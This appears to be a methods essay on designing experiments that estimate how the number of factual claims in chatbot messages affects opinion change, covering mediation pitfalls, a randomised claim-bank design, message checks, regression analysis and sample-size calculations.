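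But the first conversation may still affect the participant during the second. Changing the topic doesn't solve the problem, because she might encounter a different number of claims about trams than about facial recognition. The researcher can partly test for carry-over by leaving some second conversations unrestricted and comparing them with first conversations under the same prompt.

Imai and colleagues suggest a way to avoid carry-over in studies of racial discrimination by employers. Researchers could take real résumés from Black applicants, change only the names to white-sounding ones, and send the original and altered versions to different employers. The qualifications then stay at their natural level, and no employer sees both versions.

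The equivalent for AI is to take a message that a model wrote under the plain prompt, keep its claims, rewrite everything else in the style of the information prompt, and show the result to someone new. This works best with a single message that the model writes before hearing from the reader. The reader then can't influence the number of claims, so the researcher knows M(0) in advance and can assign people to the Y(1, M(0)) condition directly. The limitation is that this design doesn't capture how persuasion works in a conversation.

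### Nudging the number of claims

When researchers can't set a mediator exactly but can push it up or down, they can use the parallel encouragement design, in which they randomise the treatment and then randomly add a nudge. For example, a chatbot could get either the information prompt or the plain prompt, plus an extra line that tells it to use a few more facts, tells it to use a few fewer, or doesn't mention facts.

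A mild instruction to use more facts is less likely than heavy editing to make the messages strange, but the design depends on two assumptions. The exclusion restriction requires the instruction to affect opinion only through the number of claims. This assumption fails if the instruction also leads the model to choose better evidence. Monotonicity requires that the instruction never reduce the number of claims, but it could if the model responded by explaining one study at length. If both assumptions hold and the mediator has two levels, such as few or many claims, the design gives a range for the indirect effect, but only for cases in which the instruction changes the mediator as intended.

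Fu proposes another design that varies the strength of the treatment. In a campaign to raise turnout, researchers could send different numbers of letters to different groups. For chatbots, they could tell the model to include 3, 6, 9 or 12 facts and plot each group's average opinion change against its average number of claims. Differences between participants don't bias the slope, but the slope equals the effect of a claim only if the instructions' other effects are unrelated to how many claims they add. Instructions that ask for more facts will probably also produce longer messages, so the slope would have the same weakness as the published estimate of 0.30 points per claim across prompts.

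### Changing one property of a text

Pre-written messages prevent participants from influencing the number of claims, but the rest of the text can still affect persuasion. The number of claims is what Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, call a latent treatment, a property that researchers can change only by changing the text that contains it. They show that randomly assigning texts to people isn't enough to identify the effect of a latent treatment.

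In one invented example, the negativity of a campaign advert lowers turnout by 8 percentage points. But turnout is 10.7 points lower among people shown a randomly chosen negative advert than among those shown another advert, because the two sets of adverts also differ in how often they discuss policy. Even perfect randomisation balances only the people in the two groups, not the other features of the adverts they see.

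To interpret the difference as the effect of the number of claims, a researcher needs assumptions about the messages as well as the readers:

1. Each person's opinion depends only on the message she herself reads.
2. Which message she reads is unrelated to how she would respond. Random assignment ensures this.
3. The number of claims and some set of other features capture everything in the text that affects opinion, and every combination of those other features occurs with few claims as well as with many.
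4. The other features are either unrelated to the number of claims or have no effect on opinion.

The fourth assumption is the hardest to satisfy because features of text tend to occur together. *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text* (Tierney, Katta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of angry reviews that use profane language. Similarly, messages with more claims will usually be longer and more technical.

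Using only one text per condition is also a problem because the result may not hold for other texts, even if the two texts differ only in their claims. Fong and Grimmer reviewed articles from two leading political science journals and found that 97% of the 29 survey experiments had only one text per condition. In 66%, some other feature could have changed along with the one being studied. They recommend using many texts per condition, so that researchers can average over the other features and adjust for those they notice later.

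Language models can easily write many versions of a text, but it is hard to make those versions differ in only one property. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, warn that an instruction to change one concept may alter others, because models learn which concepts occur together in real texts. They propose generating the texts with an open-source model and recording its internal representation, the numbers from which it generates each text. A neural network then extracts from those numbers the other features that predict readers' responses, and the analysis adjusts for them.

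The method assumes separability, meaning that the property of interest can be changed without changing the other features that matter. Adjusting for the whole internal representation would fail, because the representation determines the number of claims and would leave no comparable texts with a different number. Imai and Nakamura suggest checking whether the other features predict the property almost perfectly, and asking a person or a model to alter only that property to see whether the estimated effect stays the same. Separability is doubtful for claims and length, because a 100-word message can't contain 40 well-explained claims.

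### A bank of claims

A better experiment would therefore set the number of claims in each message. Researchers would collect 48 checkable claims supporting each of, say, 20 policies. Fact-checkers would remove any false or misleading claims before the experiment begins, so accuracy can't vary with the number of claims. A separate group of people would then see each claim on its own and rate how good a reason it is to support the policy. The researchers would use these ratings to divide each policy's claims into a stronger and a weaker half.

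Researchers should finalize these halves before the main experiment. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2022) shows that developing a measure of text on the same data used to estimate its effect can bias the estimate or fit it to noise. It recommends splitting the sample, developing the measure on one part, and estimating the effect on the other.

In the main experiment, a computer randomly chooses the number of claims in each participant's message, the message's length, and which half the claims come from. It then draws and orders the claims at random. A language model writes the message around them without adding other checkable statements, and uses any remaining space to explain the claims or restate the proposal. Almost every participant gets a different message.

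| Words per claim (claims per 100 words) | 240-word message | 480-word message |
|---|---|---|
| 3 claims | 80 (1.25) | 160 (0.63) |
| 6 claims | 40 (2.5) | 80 (1.25) |
| 12 claims | 20 (5) | 40 (2.5) |

Including both stronger and weaker claims brings the design to 12 conditions. Most are fairly close to real messages, since the unconstrained AI in the contest with debaters averaged 294 words and nearly six claims per message.

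Comparing conditions within a column of the table shows how adding claims affects opinion at a fixed length. Comparing six claims in 240 words with 12 claims in 480 shows the effect of adding claims at a constant 40 words per claim, or 2.5 claims per 100 words. If opinion moves equally far in those two conditions but further than with three claims in 480 words, the claim rate probably matters more than the number of claims.

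### Checking the messages

The researchers should check the finished messages before anyone reads them:

- Coders who don't know the conditions, and the automatic extractor, count the claims. The averages should be close to 3, 6 and 12 at both lengths.
- Fact-checkers look at a sample again, because rewriting can turn "may reduce" into "reduces".
- Coders rate tone, certainty and clarity, and count reasons that nobody could check. A model with 480 words and only three claims may fill the space with additional arguments.
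- Raters judge how natural the text sounds. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) uses a scale for altered texts on which the best ones read like normal human writing and worse ones sound robotic.

Readers may also fail to notice the difference in the number of claims. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) assumes that the label researchers give a text matches what its readers perceive, and argues that this assumption is natural when the presence of specific words defines the treatment. The assumption is less natural for a count, since few people will notice that a message contains 12 claims. Researchers could therefore ask participants, after the final rating, how many facts they remember and how much they learned. Because these answers are post-treatment variables, the researchers shouldn't exclude people who remember little or adjust for what participants remember.

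The main analysis can be simple:

Final rating = α + β₆ × six + β₁₂ × twelve + λ × long + θ × strong + γ × initial rating + policy + error

Each word in the equation equals 1 if the message has that property and 0 if it doesn't. β₁₂ is the average effect of making 12 claims instead of 3, across both lengths and both levels of strength. Every variable on the right-hand side is either randomized or fixed before the participant reads the message, so the regression avoids the bias that comes from adjusting for claims that arose during a conversation. Adding interaction terms can test whether extra claims work better in long messages or when they are strong.

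### How many participants?

If each claim adds 0.30 points, 12 claims should move opinion 2.7 points further than 3. The number of people needed for each number of claims is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

Here Δ is the true difference and σ is the standard deviation of the ratings after adjusting for initial ratings. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

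| Standard deviation | To detect 2.7 points | To detect 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 485 per number of claims | 3,530 |
| 20 points | 860 | 6,280 |
| 25 points | 1,350 | 9,810 |

The standard deviation of 15 is an assumption. It would be right if final ratings had a standard deviation of 25 and correlated at 0.8 with initial ratings, since 25 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 15. A pilot study would give a better estimate.

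It makes sense to plan for the larger samples, because the 0.30 slope probably includes effects of length and quality. The comparison between a single message and a conversation about conspiracy theories gave only about 0.12 points per claim. At that rate, nine extra claims would add about 1.1 points. With 485 people assigned to each number of claims, the confidence interval would extend 1.9 points either side of the estimate, or 0.21 points per claim. An estimate of zero would then rule out an effect of 0.30 points per claim but not 0.20. With 3,530 people assigned to each, the interval would extend 0.7 points either side, or 0.08 per claim. Testing three different numbers of claims would then require about 10,600 people, far fewer than the 2025 experiments recruited.

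Detecting a 2.7-point difference between the effects of extra claims in long and short messages takes four times as many people as detecting a 2.7-point effect overall. Testing whether each claim or each doubling adds the same amount takes even more. If 12 claims add 2.7 points compared with 3, then 6 claims should add 0.9 points if each claim counts equally and 1.35 if each doubling does. Distinguishing these reliably would take more than 13,000 people for each number of claims tested.

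Adding participants can't make up for having too few policies. If the true effect of the nine extra claims varies between policies with a standard deviation of 2 points, testing twenty policies leaves a standard error of at least about 0.45 points when generalising to other policies, however many people take part.

### What this experiment would leave open

The number of words in a message is the number of claims multiplied by the average number of words per claim, so a researcher can't change the number of claims while keeping both other quantities fixed. Adding claims leaves less explanation for each if the length is fixed, or makes the message longer if the explanation per claim is fixed. The experiment can measure both comparisons, but "the effect of one more claim, with everything else the same" is ambiguous until the researcher specifies which is meant.

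With random draws, the additional claims are also as strong on average as the first few, whereas a real persuader may use the best ones first. Suppose the three best claims are worth 0.5 points each, the next three 0.3 each and the last six 0.1 each. Going from the best 3 to all 12 adds 1.5 points, but going from a random 3 to all 12 adds 2.25 on average. An extra condition that always uses the highest-rated claims would show how much this matters. That condition could still fail to account for overlap, since two good reasons may make the same point.

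A message with 12 claims can also be written in countless ways. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) defines the effect of one part of a text as an average over all possible variations of the rest. An experiment can only average over the variations it produces. Using a different set of claims, or a different model to write the text around them, could change that average even if the analysis were flawless.

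The biggest loss is the conversation, in which a chatbot can choose a claim that answers an objection and a participant can challenge the chatbot's claims. To keep some of this, researchers could fix the conversation at three rounds and randomly limit the model to one, two or four claims per message. The model would choose suitable claims from the bank, and the program would use the same delay in every condition. Comparing participants by their assigned limit would preserve the benefits of randomisation, even if the model sometimes broke the limit.

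But the limit could affect persuasion in other ways. If a participant asks for three statistics and the model may give only one, it has to ignore part of her question. Participants in the experiments that removed facts complained about that kind of evasion. A higher limit also gives the model more chances to match its claims to her concerns, so the effect would combine the number of claims with their relevance. I would run the fixed-message experiment first because its results are easier to interpret, then use the conversations to see how much changes when people can reply.

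### What to report from existing data

Most researchers will have transcripts from an experiment that randomised only prompts or models. Randomisation still lets them estimate each prompt's effect on opinion and on the number of claims. Readers also need the average number of words, the claim rate, the number of turns and the reply time for each prompt to see what else changed. The full range of claim counts under each prompt would show whether the counts overlap enough to compare prompts at equal counts.

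A paper should describe a slope across conditions as an association, for example "prompts that produced ten more claims moved opinion 3 points further". It should not call a share of variance explained a proportion mediated. A paper that claims a proportion mediated should specify which natural indirect effect it estimated, list the assumptions and include a sensitivity analysis for confounding.

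The controlled direct effect is often more realistic to estimate. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, in *Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias*, describe a way to estimate it from existing data, along with a sensitivity analysis. The researcher usually starts by regressing opinion on the prompt, the number of claims, participants' backgrounds and measured confounders such as message length. She then subtracts the estimated contribution of the claims from each person's rating and compares the prompts without adjusting for length.

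Unlike the natural indirect effect, this estimate can adjust for confounders that the prompt changed, as long as she has measured them. She hasn't measured engagement in World B, for example, so the estimate can't adjust for it.

Human coders should also check the claim counts for messages from every prompt and model. Publishing the messages would let other researchers recount the claims under a different rule and use them in the bank.
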